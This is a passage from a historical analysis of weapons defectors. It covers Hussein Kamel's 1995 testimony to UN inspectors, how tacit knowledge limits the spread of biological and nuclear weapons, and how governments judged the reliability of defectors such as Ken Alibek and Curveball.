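The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, later worked out how the boxes had got there. In 1991 Kamel had ordered the weapons establishments to gather their technical documents and give them to the security services, which moved them between hiding places for four years. Some of the nuclear files spent time in a railway car that shuttled across western Iraq. When Kamel fled, Saddam Hussein's son Qusay asked the colonel in charge where the documents were. The colonel's former commander, Kamal Mustafa, had him truck them out of Baghdad and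 then told him to burn them. After nearly two days the colonel's men had burned about a quarter. Then somebody realised that the papers could be used to incriminate Kamel, and on new orders the men drove the rest to his farm by night.

The inspectors therefore received only what remained of the archive after a fire and possibly some sorting. Gellman said that the biological papers described only research and did not mention putting agents into weapons, although Iraqi officials had admitted three days earlier that they had done this. The chemical production records covered seven months of 1988. In November Ekeus told Iraqi officials he was convinced that some of the most important papers, held by the defence ministry and the military industries, were still missing.

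Even so, the papers helped the inspectors in ways that an interview could not have. UNSCOM's chemical experts found evidence about the nerve agent VX in them and put it to their Iraqi counterparts, who then acknowledged a much larger and more advanced programme than they had declared. Other papers showed that the chemical weapons plants had supported the biological and nuclear programmes, and that foreign suppliers were far more involved than Iraq had admitted. UNSCOM told the Security Council in its December report, another United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), that the documents had considerably speeded up its work. The UN later destroyed the plants at Al Hakam and Daura that had served the biological programme.

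UNSCOM badly needed the help that Kamel's defection gave it in August 1995. In June it had reported that Iraq had met most of its obligations on chemical weapons and missiles. Robin Wright, a reporter who covered the inspections, told Frontline that many inspectors had been ready to recommend accepting that Iraq had given up most of its weapons. Richard Haass, then at the Brookings Institution, recalled critics who said UNSCOM was "looking in dry holes". After the defection, that argument was much harder to make.

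### Three hours in Amman

Ekeus flew on to Jordan and met Kamel on the evening of 22 August. He brought Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, and someone from King Hussein's court interpreted. The meeting lasted about three hours. Smidovich's notes became UNSCOM's fifteen-page *Note for the File* (1995). It is one questioner's English record of answers Kamel gave in Arabic, though journalists later called it a transcript. The interpreter or Smidovich could have got a tense or a number wrong.

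The inspectors already knew a lot by that evening, and their questions often contained the answer. When Ekeus asked whether there had been any missile warheads with biological agents, Kamel said, "Yes, but very few." Ekeus then suggested 25, and Kamel said yes. Kamel had volunteered only "very few", and Iraqi officials had given Ekeus the number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement is weak confirmation of it.

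Several times, Kamel confirmed details that his interviewers had supplied. He could not remember the name of a scientist who had led the early biological work until Smidovich offered it. Asked whether there had been research on Ebola and haemorrhagic fevers, he said yes, but added that he did not recall medical names. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times reported this answer as a statement by Kamel that Iraq had experimented with the Ebola virus.

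Kamel did not agree to everything, however. Zifferero tried to correct his figure for electricity use, but Kamel stuck to it. When Zifferero showed him a document that someone had supposedly sent him, Kamel called it a forgery and pointed out mistakes, and Zifferero said the agency had come to the same conclusion. Kamel also denied that Iraq had begun a crash programme after August 1990 to make a bomb out of reactor fuel, although Iraq had conceded this. He was probably wrong, since the IAEA concluded that the programme could have shortened Iraq's path to a nuclear weapon.

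Kamel gave the inspectors his most useful information without being asked for it. He told them about nuclear equipment that workers had dug up at a new site a few months earlier. He said that the Special Guards, who protected the regime, were hiding two Russian missile launchers, one of them in pieces, in the same place as computer disks on the nuclear programme. He did not know the location, but he named two men who did, Qusay and Kamal Mustafa. He said that staff of the military industries had been told to take documents home. He also sent for a major in his entourage, who confirmed that moulds for making missiles had been on his own farm until 1992. The inspectors could follow up leads like these without relying on Kamel's memory for numbers.

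Zifferero had flattered Kamel by saying that his memory was a legend in Iraq. But Kamel could not say for certain whether one of the biological agents had ever been put into munitions, he did not know the medical terms, and he was vague about whether Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons before the 1991 war. As a minister with no scientific training, he might well have remembered his orders and his subordinates better than the contents of a warhead.

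### "Nothing remained"

Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents. Kamel said, "Nothing remained." When asked whether the destruction took place before or after inspections began, he said after. Smidovich objected that UNSCOM could not find any traces. Kamel then said that the destruction took place before the inspectors arrived, and that they had found the burial place. A moment later he said it happened in the month they arrived, and that he could not remember the details.

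These answers may be less contradictory than they look. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam Hussein ordered Kamel to destroy undeclared weapons in July 1991, after inspections had begun. Iraqi troops could have emptied a site after inspectors arrived in the country but before they reached that site. However, Kamel did not explain it this way, and inspectors needed a date and a place to check the story.

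He was more definite about the other weapons. By his account, Iraq had destroyed them but kept what it needed to start again. He said there was "not a single missile left", but Iraq still had blueprints and moulds for making more, and had kept the launchers because they were "the first step to return to production". It also had the nuclear blueprints on microfiches. He said he had personally ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, and then that all weapons, "biological, chemical, missile, nuclear", were destroyed.

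Smidovich then asked why Iraq had kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons when it had destroyed all the biological ones. The premise contradicted what Kamel had just told him, but Kamel did not correct it. He answered that missiles and chemicals were "real weapons" and that the main worry had been Iran, then ended the discussion by saying "So enough for today." He may have thought Smidovich was asking about the time before the destruction, or he may have been avoiding the question. The note is therefore less clear on this point than people who quote its best-known sentence tend to suggest.

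UNSCOM also had its own reasons to doubt any Iraqi claim of destruction. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, in breach of Resolution 687, and had produced little paperwork to prove it. It had also lied about what it destroyed. In 1992 it declared destroying 89 missiles, but UNSCOM worked out in 1995 that the real number was 83. Iraq had added the other six to hide that it was making its own engines. UNSCOM concluded that it would have to recheck everything Iraq had said about destroying weapons.

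Ekeus said in 2003 that many weapons had not been destroyed at the time, though he thought Kamel may have believed what he said. British officials had doubts about the chemical weapons in particular. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records that Tim Dowse, who later headed the government's Assessments Staff, said there was some doubt whether Kamel was in a position to know about them. Kamel said he had given the order to destroy them, but a minister can give an order without knowing how fully his subordinates carried it out.

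There was also good reason to take Kamel seriously. Aziz was telling Ekeus that same month that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, and Kamel agreed with him on this point even though he hated the government Aziz spoke for and wanted foreign help to replace it. Kamel would have pleased his hosts more by describing a hidden arsenal. He may have had a motive to deny that one existed, since he hoped to rule Iraq and would have wanted the sanctions lifted, but he had much less reason to lie about it than Aziz did.

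UNSCOM did not publish Kamel's statement. Ekeus spoke to television cameras in Amman the next day, according to Reuters' *JORDAN* (1995), and UNSCOM's October report told the Security Council only that he had met Kamel and that "useful information was obtained". Newsweek later reported that the inspectors had kept quiet to bluff Saddam Hussein into disclosing more. The bluff made sense in the autumn of 1995. Iraqi officials were confessing to things because they thought Kamel might already have revealed them, and they would have had less reason to continue if they had known how much he had forgotten. Publication would also have let Iraq cite Kamel in arguing for an end to sanctions while it was still withholding papers. But UNSCOM got most of the benefit of secrecy within months, and the statement was still secret long after Kamel returned to Iraq and was killed there in February 1996.

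### Kamel in the case for war

President George W. Bush cited Kamel in a televised speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, the week Congress was due to vote on authorising a war. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used information from Kamel at the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Neither mentioned that Kamel had said the weapons were destroyed.

On 24 February, less than a month before the invasion, the Newsweek reporter John Barry published the contents of the UN note. Newsweek reported that Kamel had told the same story to the CIA and to British intelligence. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* quoted a CIA spokesman, Bill Harlow, calling the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Democracy Now!, an American news programme, accused the US and British governments of manipulating evidence and complained that most of the American press had ignored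 the story. The day after the report appeared, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, cited Kamel in the House of Commons, but he did not mention the destruction either. By late April the UN had released the note. It shows that Newsweek was right about what Kamel told the inspectors, but it does not establish what he told the CIA.

It was fair to cite Kamel as proof that Iraq had deceived the inspectors for four years, and one could honestly doubt the destruction, as Ekeus did. But a government that publicly relies on a witness should disclose when he has also contradicted its main claim, and explain why it doesn't believe him. People who heard Bush and Powell could not weigh Kamel's statement because it was still secret. Blair's listeners could have read about it in Newsweek, but the CIA had already denied the report.

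### What the searchers found

The Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening part of its final report, that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction "was essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. He had no written plan. He told his scientists to preserve plans in their minds, and Aziz said he preferred knowledge in people's heads to documents that inspectors might find.

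Kamel had therefore been right on both of his main points, that the weapons were gone and that Iraq had kept the means to make them again. He exaggerated his own part in destroying the weapons, since UNSCOM itself had supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks. He also correctly told the inspectors that Kamal Mustafa was hiding the documents. Mustafa had been giving orders to move and burn them only days before. Kamel correctly predicted that the inspectors would have "a new war of searches". UNSCOM began to look more for papers than for weapons, and to inspect places connected with the most senior people in the regime. Scott Ritter, one of its inspectors, told Frontline that it started to collect intelligence as well as assess it. The standoffs over access ended in December 1998, when UNSCOM left Iraq and the United States and Britain launched air strikes.

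Hussein Kamel was misleading about his own role in hiding the programmes. At the end of the interview he dismissed as a joke the idea that he was responsible for Iraq's failure to disclose them, but the Iraq Survey Group found that he and Qusay had been behind the effort to hide the documents. In 1991 he told Saddam Hussein's secretary that there was no need to declare the biological programme and that he would have scientists hide the evidence in their homes. Two senior scientists recalled him promising in a 1993 speech that the weapons programmes would resume and expand when the inspectors left.

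The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, and it warned that many of them blamed people who were dead, as Kamel and Qusay were by then. But the story of the farm also implicates lower-ranking officers, and the pebbles on the boxes fit it. Kamel probably hid the papers, as Baghdad alleged, but did so for the regime.

Iraq had admitted to an offensive biological programme before Kamel fled, and to the filled bombs and warheads before he met the inspectors, although Frontline's introduction to its interviews credits him with revealing an extensive programme. Iraq also disclosed the papers on the farm. Kamel's testimony on VX would have misled the inspectors if they had relied on it. He told them that Iraq had put it into bombs at the end of the war with Iran and then stopped, and only the documents showed how large the programme had been. Kamel himself disclosed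 the hidden launchers and disks, the names of the men who knew where they were, and the documents in people's homes. He also said that the weapons no longer existed.

His flight still deserves credit for most of what Iraq disclosed that August. Iraq had kept up its denials through four years of inspections and sanctions, but began making disclosures within days of his arrival in Jordan. It would probably have done the same if he had refused to talk, as long as Baghdad did not know he was refusing.

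### How the CIA read the disclosures

In January 2006 the CIA completed *Misreading Intentions*, a secret review of how its analysts had misjudged Iraq. The National Security Archive (2012), a private research group in Washington, saw the review cited in a footnote in a Senate report and asked for its release, which took almost six years. The CIA blacked out much of the text.

In the passages printed by Time, the reviewers judged that Iraqi leaders panicked in 1991 when the inspections were more intrusive than they had expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared and the evidence that it had existed. In 1995, fearing what Kamel would reveal, they decided that large-scale deception could not go on and switched to disclosure and better cooperation. The reviewers called these moves "clumsy but genuine". American analysts took them as further proof that Iraq could hide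 things and would go on doing so.

Iraq's new declarations showed that the old ones had been lies, and the farm documents showed how much it had been able to hide. An analyst in 1996 could reasonably have concluded either that there was more to find or that Iraq had now confessed to nearly everything. The missing records didn't settle the question, because they were just as likely if Iraq had destroyed its weapons in secret as if it still had some. That left Iraq's reputation, and CIA reviewers later admitted that once someone has proved to be an effective deceiver, this weighs heavily with analysts. *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes their finding that analysts spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that its statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate".

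Iraq had not stopped lying altogether. UNSCOM reported in December 1995 that Iraq seemed to have kept buying missile parts abroad and working on missiles with a forbidden range, none of which appeared in its new declarations. Iraq had also staged the discovery on the farm, and the inspectors saw through it at once. The reviewers thought analysts had noticed real deceptions like these but had misunderstood the reasons for them. A paranoid dictatorship, as they put it, also had its reputation and its own security to protect.

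Kamel also misjudged how Iraq would respond to his defection. When Ekeus told him in Amman that Iraq had started to change its policy after he left, Kamel answered that the government would never change and would go back to its old ways if he stopped making public statements for three weeks. The CIA's reviewers later agreed with Ekeus. Kamel knew from experience how the regime had behaved up to 7 August, but he had no inside knowledge of how it decided to respond to his departure.

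## How much of a weapons programme one expert can carry

Saddam Hussein was counting on the scientists whom Hussein Kamel had left behind to preserve the knowledge behind his weapons programme. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that a Biopreparat scientist would take his skills to Iran or North Korea and help make weapons there. Pasechnik and Alibek both had such skills, but how much either man could have rebuilt abroad depends on how much of a programme's knowledge one person has.

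### Knowledge in documents, people and teams

Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, numbers or drawings, such as a design or a laboratory protocol. Anyone can copy it, and it lasts as long as the paper or disk that holds it. Know-how, which scholars call tacit knowledge, is harder to pass on. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea in Britain in the mid-twentieth century, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps his balance without being able to explain how, and an experienced biologist may say that her cells look happy but be unable to explain what makes them look that way.

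*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, E. O. Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without hiring one of his students. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Dennis uses the story to show that skill moves with the people who have it. The story also shows that one person can be enough, at least when he joins a leading physicist who has the support of an institution.

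An expert also brings proof that something can be done. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists hung sapphire from a greased thread to measure its quality, and reported readings so high that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory. He greased the thread with oil from human skin, instead of the animal grease his hosts had used, and got the high readings in front of them. Although the trick was easy to describe, the British needed about a year of practice to get the same readings, according to *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. They had no reason to spend a year on it until they had seen it work.

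Communal knowledge is spread across a team, and no single member holds all of it. A biological weapons programme needs microbiologists, production engineers, munitions designers and people who run animal tests, and each group depends on what the others have learned. In the Soviet Union these groups often worked in different cities. Workers at the army's Sverdlovsk site assembled munitions for all types of biological agents, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*.

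Unlike documents, know-how fades when people stop practising it, and communal knowledge can disappear when a team breaks up, even if every member is still alive. A programme that survived only in the minds of Iraqi scientists would therefore have lost more of its skill than of its plans. Nobody knows how quickly skills fade. Kathleen Vogel, who has studied the Soviet programme for many years, argued in *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) that governments needed new ways to measure how weapons scientists' knowledge erodes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the guest on the podcast, said she had tried to work out how long expertise takes to fade and found that it depends on the surroundings. She expects that a Soviet weapons scientist idle for thirty years would need time to recover his skills, but less than a newcomer would need to learn them.

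### Why so few programmes succeed

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, studied why so few states have made working biological weapons, even though the microbes and equipment have civilian uses and are far less scarce than the material for a nuclear bomb. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), her first article, argued that gathering the information and the experts is not enough, because success also depends on how a programme organises and manages them. She expanded the argument into a 2014 book with the same title.

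Her starting point is that documents record only part of the work. Scientists change a procedure as they go and don't always write the change down, sometimes because they don't realise that it mattered. In a set of reviews of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Egert cites her example of a controversial bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but was published as an eight-page article. These figures overstate the difficulty for a later reader, who would not have to repeat the false starts and would know from the beginning that the experiment had worked.

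She also argues that skill is tied to the particular equipment, supplies and building with which people learned to get results. A Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory before he mastered one step of a published procedure. When he went home, he could no longer do it, and the scientists involved thought the water might have been different. A defector leaves his laboratory behind, so he too might have to relearn things he could do well there. The new programme might also work on a different organism, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that experience with one agent helps very little with another.

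Her third premise is that a team has knowledge and skills that no single member has. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said that of course they could, and that it was easy. She then asked him to go through the work step by step. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and of skills that no one person would have. "I guess it's not that simple," he concluded, in her retelling. American veterans of weapons work changed their minds in the same way. A defector being debriefed can likewise sincerely overestimate how much of the work he could do alone.

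Finally, she argues that secrecy hinders learning. People pass on know-how by working side by side and talking, but a secret programme keeps them apart. The Soviet authorities deliberately avoided links between institutes, which caused serious trouble when a process had to move from a laboratory to a factory. Harsh punishment for failure also led staff in both the Soviet and Iraqi programmes to report false results. Separating staff limits what an individual defector can carry, as the programmes' designers intended. But the separation was never complete, because military scientists told Biopreparat colleagues some of what they were not supposed to hear, both at work and while relaxing.

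The four premises explain well why programmes are slow and wasteful. By her figures, the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion over sixty years, and its work on genetically engineered agents did not get beyond an exploratory stage. That fits Pasechnik's statement that the experiments on antibiotic-resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left. Iraq's programme, with about a hundred people, produced bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents. But the Soviet programme was as secret as any, and by Alibek's account it still built up large stocks, so secrecy and poor management evidently did not stop a state that was willing to keep paying.

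It is also hard to tell how much of each failure came from missing know-how. The book compares five programmes: those of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. They differed in money, political support, management and ambition as well as skill, and five cases are too few to separate these causes. Eden, for example, attributes the modest American results mainly to poor coordination and low priority.

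### Moving anthrax work to Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union once had difficulty moving a weapons project between two of its own sites, even though nobody was trying to prevent it. After the 1979 accident, the army cut back its anthrax work at Sverdlovsk, and Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, took it over. Alibek ran the plant for much of the 1980s before his promotion to Moscow.

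Core specialists and equipment moved to the plant from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, according to *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, a profile of the site by NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats. By 1988, about four years after the first transfers, the plant had developed the deadliest form of anthrax in the Soviet arsenal. Alibek had advantages that a defector in a foreign country would lack. Experienced people from Sverdlovsk came with their own equipment, and presumably with the army's written procedures, and the state that had ordered the work paid for it and protected it.

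These dates are weaker evidence for the theory than they first appear. The specialists at Stepnogorsk spent some of the four years bringing a new plant into operation and making the weapon more dangerous than the earlier Soviet version, not just relearning how to make it. They also never had to prove that they could make it in quantity. Western experts estimated that the plant could produce 300 tons in ten months, but full production never took place. The move shows that a whole group of specialists, with every kind of official help, needed years to deliver a result at a new site, but it doesn't show how many of those years they would have saved if know-how were as easy to move as documents.

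Vector, the virus centre at Koltsovo, is a cleaner example because its staff were learning rather than inventing. When it opened in the 1970s, it recruited excellent virologists from Novosibirsk, and weapons scientists from another Soviet institute trained them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that the recruits still needed about five years of practice to master the weapons side of the work. Veterans of the American programme, who had started with no weapons experience, told her they had needed about two decades. The gap is only a rough guide to the teachers' effect, because much else differed between the two countries and the veterans were recalling events from long before. But it suggests that the teachers saved Vector many years, and that excellent virologists needed several years to learn the work even with experienced teachers.

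From a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, Vogel similarly concluded in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that a militarily useful biological weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Making one capable of mass casualties also takes skills that the people who once did the work built up through experience.

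### Plans for the atomic bomb

The idea that weapons depend on know-how became well known through work on nuclear design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers. They argued that if design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. The physics would still be in textbooks, but building a bomb would be closer to inventing it again than to copying it.

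In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, they still took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain's attempt at a copy took even longer, although it had sent several scientists to Los Alamos.

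However, the comparison with the Americans does not show that the documents were of little use. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and that would have taken years even with perfect know-how. How much Fuchs helped depends on how long Soviet physicists would have needed without him, which nobody can observe.

Livermore is a better example because it involves no foreign country and no ruined economy. The United States opened Livermore as its second weapons laboratory in 1952, and its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed. Dennis recounts that one of them did not knock down the tower that held the device. But the Livermore team had deliberately tried new designs and materials, and might have succeeded at once if they had copied existing ones.

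Experienced nuclear designers are also rare. Dennis reports that the American laboratories take roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that they had only about fifty even at the height of the Cold War. A designer who left for another country would have taken with him judgement that few people anywhere had, but he would still have needed others to machine the parts and assemble the weapon.

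In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their article, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their theory is mainly about the sophisticated and reliable weapons that large states want.

### What A. Q. Khan took home

A. Q. Khan's career is the best-known objection to this. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He went home with centrifuge designs, and Pakistan built its enrichment programme on them. He was not a defector, since he left an open country freely and returned to his own. But he and his documents seem to have saved Pakistan years of work on getting the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part of making one.

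Besides documents, Khan brought experience from working in the industry, so he could tell his colleagues what the drawings meant. He also joined a government that badly wanted a bomb and could give him staff, money and time. A centrifuge is easier to transfer this way than a biological process, because metal parts made to the same drawing behave in much the same way, while living organisms change and react to small differences in handling. But even machines take skill to run, and Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that Iraq, which bought a lot of nuclear equipment before 1991, needed time to develop that skill.

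Pakistan also seems to have received a transfer that helped much less. Dennis cites, with some caution, news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. He judges that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's development of its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. This judgement has the same weakness as the one about Fuchs, since nobody knows how long they would have taken without the gift.

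Libya is a clearer contrast. Khan later promised its government a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Dennis finds it entirely unclear who in Libya could have used such a system, and notes that Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills needed to assemble a weapon. Khan could give Libya more than he had given Pakistan, but Libya had no comparable body of engineers to use it and never built a bomb.

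Iran appears to have used a foreign expert in a more limited way. Dennis, relying on a 2011 IAEA report and commentary on it, writes that Iran seems to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about one specialised component. Dennis adds that the engineers might have managed without the scientist's help. A state that already has most of what it needs can look for someone to fill a particular gap.

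Dennis therefore calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. A programme without it takes longer and fails more often in its early stages, but a determined state can still succeed. Khan's case fits this view. It contradicts only the stronger claim that one person cannot carry weapons knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument does not require.

### Machines that replace skill

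The need for know-how can also shrink over time. PCR, a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with what biologists called "golden hands". Manufacturers then built the procedure into a machine, so a laboratory now needs someone trained to use the machine instead. Dennis concludes that what counts as tacit knowledge changes as people standardise a technique and build it into equipment.

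The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes a concern that advances in biotechnology could make biological weapons more accessible to people with less tacit knowledge. Scientists announced CRISPR, a gene-editing method, in 2012 as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book. Researchers could already cut and paste DNA, but CRISPR made it much faster and more precise. Eden likewise asks whether the book's claims will still hold for such tools, and leaves the question open.

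Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new equipment rarely automates a whole task. Someone still has to do part of it by hand, adapt the machine to local conditions and notice when it has gone wrong. She adds that going from success in a laboratory to a working weapon has often taken decades.

Her reply is convincing for the tools of 2014 but much less so as a forecast. PCR also once needed exceptional manual skill, and expert users in the early years could have given good reasons why it always would. But the number of different steps in a weapons programme still supports her conclusion. Companies automate the steps that many paying customers need, and a programme also includes work that has no civilian market. Machines also don't supply managers who can coordinate the stages. The barrier is lower wherever civilian industry has already done the work, and researchers have begun to run trials of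 whether AI models can help novices with the rest.

### Should the teams have stayed together?

These arguments had practical consequences in the 1990s, when thousands of Soviet weapons scientists lost their pay or their purpose. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, listed three main concerns: the "brain drain" of former specialists, the smuggling of microbes and the export of equipment. The United States responded by paying scientists to do peaceful research at their old institutes, often on the same organisms as before. Officials then knew where the scientists were, and the scientists had less reason to go to Iran or North Korea.

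Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this policy was sensible in the early 2000s but later changed her mind about part of it. She thinks it worked well at institutes where the important knowledge belonged mainly to individuals. At others, the knowledge belonged to teams, and paying a team to stay together and keep working on its old organisms also preserved its weapons knowledge. She considers this the greater danger, because the team could go abroad as a group or resume weapons work if Russia restarted its programme.

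Her point about Russia is the stronger of the two. A team that had never dispersed would make it easier to restart the standby plants that Alibek had warned about, whereas it is harder to imagine a whole department moving abroad unnoticed. But breaking up the teams would have been risky too, since scientists without a salary or colleagues would have been easier for a foreign recruiter to approach. Moving them into ordinary civilian work, on other organisms and with other people, would have dealt with both problems, but only if somebody had found and paid for the jobs. The American programmes were a reasonable choice in an emergency, but governments should have reviewed them institute by institute once it had passed.

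### What one scientist adds

A state that already has laboratories, money and trained staff could gain a great deal from one experienced scientist. He can warn it against approaches that failed elsewhere, show it that a result is possible and train people who know enough to learn from him. He would probably save it years on the problems he knows well, and much less time on the rest. The help he can give also depends on his former position. Pasechnik could have helped most with processes and equipment, and Alibek could have helped most where specialists were competent but badly coordinated, but neither could have replaced the military institutes.

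The same scientist adds much less to a group that has no programme. He would have to cover several specialities himself and train beginners in all of them while everyone stayed hidden. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage. It lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. One veteran of a state programme would probably have helped it avoid some mistakes, but he could not have done the work of the team it lacked.

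This is a reason to doubt that such a group could build an arsenal, but not to doubt that it could kill people. Most of the evidence concerns weapons that an army could store and rely on, and a group that accepts less reliable weapons needs less skill. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons work had failed, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

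## How governments judged whether defectors were right

A government that questions a defector about a closed state can rarely go and check what he says, so it has to judge his testimony by what it knows about him and by whatever other evidence it has. By contrast, a laboratory that hires an experienced scientist soon learns whether he can do the work.

People often confuse four questions about a defector: whether he is who he says he is, whether he saw or did the thing himself, whether he believes what he is saying, and whether it is true. The answer can be yes to some and no to others. Until December 1991, Alibek believed that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. In his memoir, quoted in The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "the victims of our own gullibility". An American who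 questioned him in 1990 would have met a very senior official who was sincere but wrong about something important.

### How far Alibek's experience reached

The Americans had little reason to doubt who Alibek was, since some of their officials had met him on the Soviet delegation's tour. The cover of *Biohazard*, by Alibek and Handelman, slightly overstates his rank by calling him "the man who ran it", although he was first deputy to Yury Kalinin.

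Alibek was most reliable on production, because he had done it himself. Hollon's *Ken Alibek* describes a Sunday evening in 1983 when he was called to a plant he directed and walked alone into a room that a leak might have contaminated. A Soviet document also supports his testimony that the country had finished weapons. In a letter of May 1990, Lev Zaikov told Gorbachev that by 1985 the defence ministry had 12 "recipes" and the means of using them, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Zaikov misled Gorbachev on other points, but he had no obvious reason to invent weapons that his own side was denying.

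Alibek's account of engineered smallpox has weaker support. He described a "chimera", a smallpox virus spliced with genes from other viruses. Christopher Davis of British intelligence told Frontline that this work was "right at the edge" of the programme, where people work on weapons for the distant future. The University of Maryland slides list a Soviet project called Chimera, but the hybrids they mention used the virus in the smallpox vaccine, not smallpox itself. According to the slides, none of the agents in the Soviet stockpile had been genetically modified. Alibek was probably right about the direction of the research, but there is little evidence that it had produced a weapon.

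The same slides reject Alibek's story of the 1988 meeting about long-range missiles with biological warheads. According to them, work on such a missile began in the 1970s and stalled, American intelligence does not believe the weapon ever existed, and Alibek did not mention it in his debriefings. A claim that first appears in a memoir deserves suspicion, because the debriefers had no chance to question it. But the meeting could have taken place even if the weapon was never built, and outsiders cannot check what he told his debriefers because the records are secret.

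Alibek had no first-hand knowledge of Iraq or North Korea, yet he warned that both might have smallpox, and in early 2003 he said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Searchers found no biological weapons in Iraq, and according to the University of Maryland slides, no pathogens left the Soviet programme for other countries after 1992. Alibek gave these warnings as a well-informed commentator, but audiences who had heard him describe his own factories could easily have taken him for a witness.

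*Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, a 2007 Los Angeles Times investigation, reported the views of people who had dealt with Alibek. Philip Russell, a retired army general and physician who had advised the government on biodefence, had come to think some of Alibek's recollections were more fanciful than precise. Russell said that Alibek, when pressed, sometimes turned out to have heard a claim from somebody else. His example was Alibek's account of smallpox with Ebola genes, which Russell thought was probably untrue.

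The newspaper also reported that officials still valued Alibek's description of the Soviet programme. Thomas Monath, a vaccine scientist, credited him with driving the concern about smallpox, and Kenneth Bernard, who had advised President Bush on biodefence, said his effect had been "substantial and profound". Both men were describing his influence, which does not show that his claims were accurate. Alibek defended himself in the same article.

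He also had money at stake. By his own count he had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts, and fear of biological attack helped create demand for his research. This is a good reason to check his warnings about future threats, but a much weaker reason to doubt his account of Soviet production, because he described the programme to his debriefers before he had a biodefence business to promote. He did have another interest when he arrived, since, like almost every defector, he needed his new country to find him useful.

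### An engineer called Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. His story became the main basis for the American belief in 2002 that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. After the invasion, President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) opens with a letter in which the members told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

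The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the first chapter of its report, traces how Curveball's information reached US intelligence agencies. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost a hundred of his reports to the other agencies without trying to vet him. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him.

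CIA analysts found Curveball's reports detailed, technically sound and consistent with what they already knew about Iraq. This was evidence that the laboratories he described could work, but not that he had seen one. An engineer could have worked out a plausible design himself, and a CIA officer later pointed out that some of Curveball's knowledge could have come from published material.

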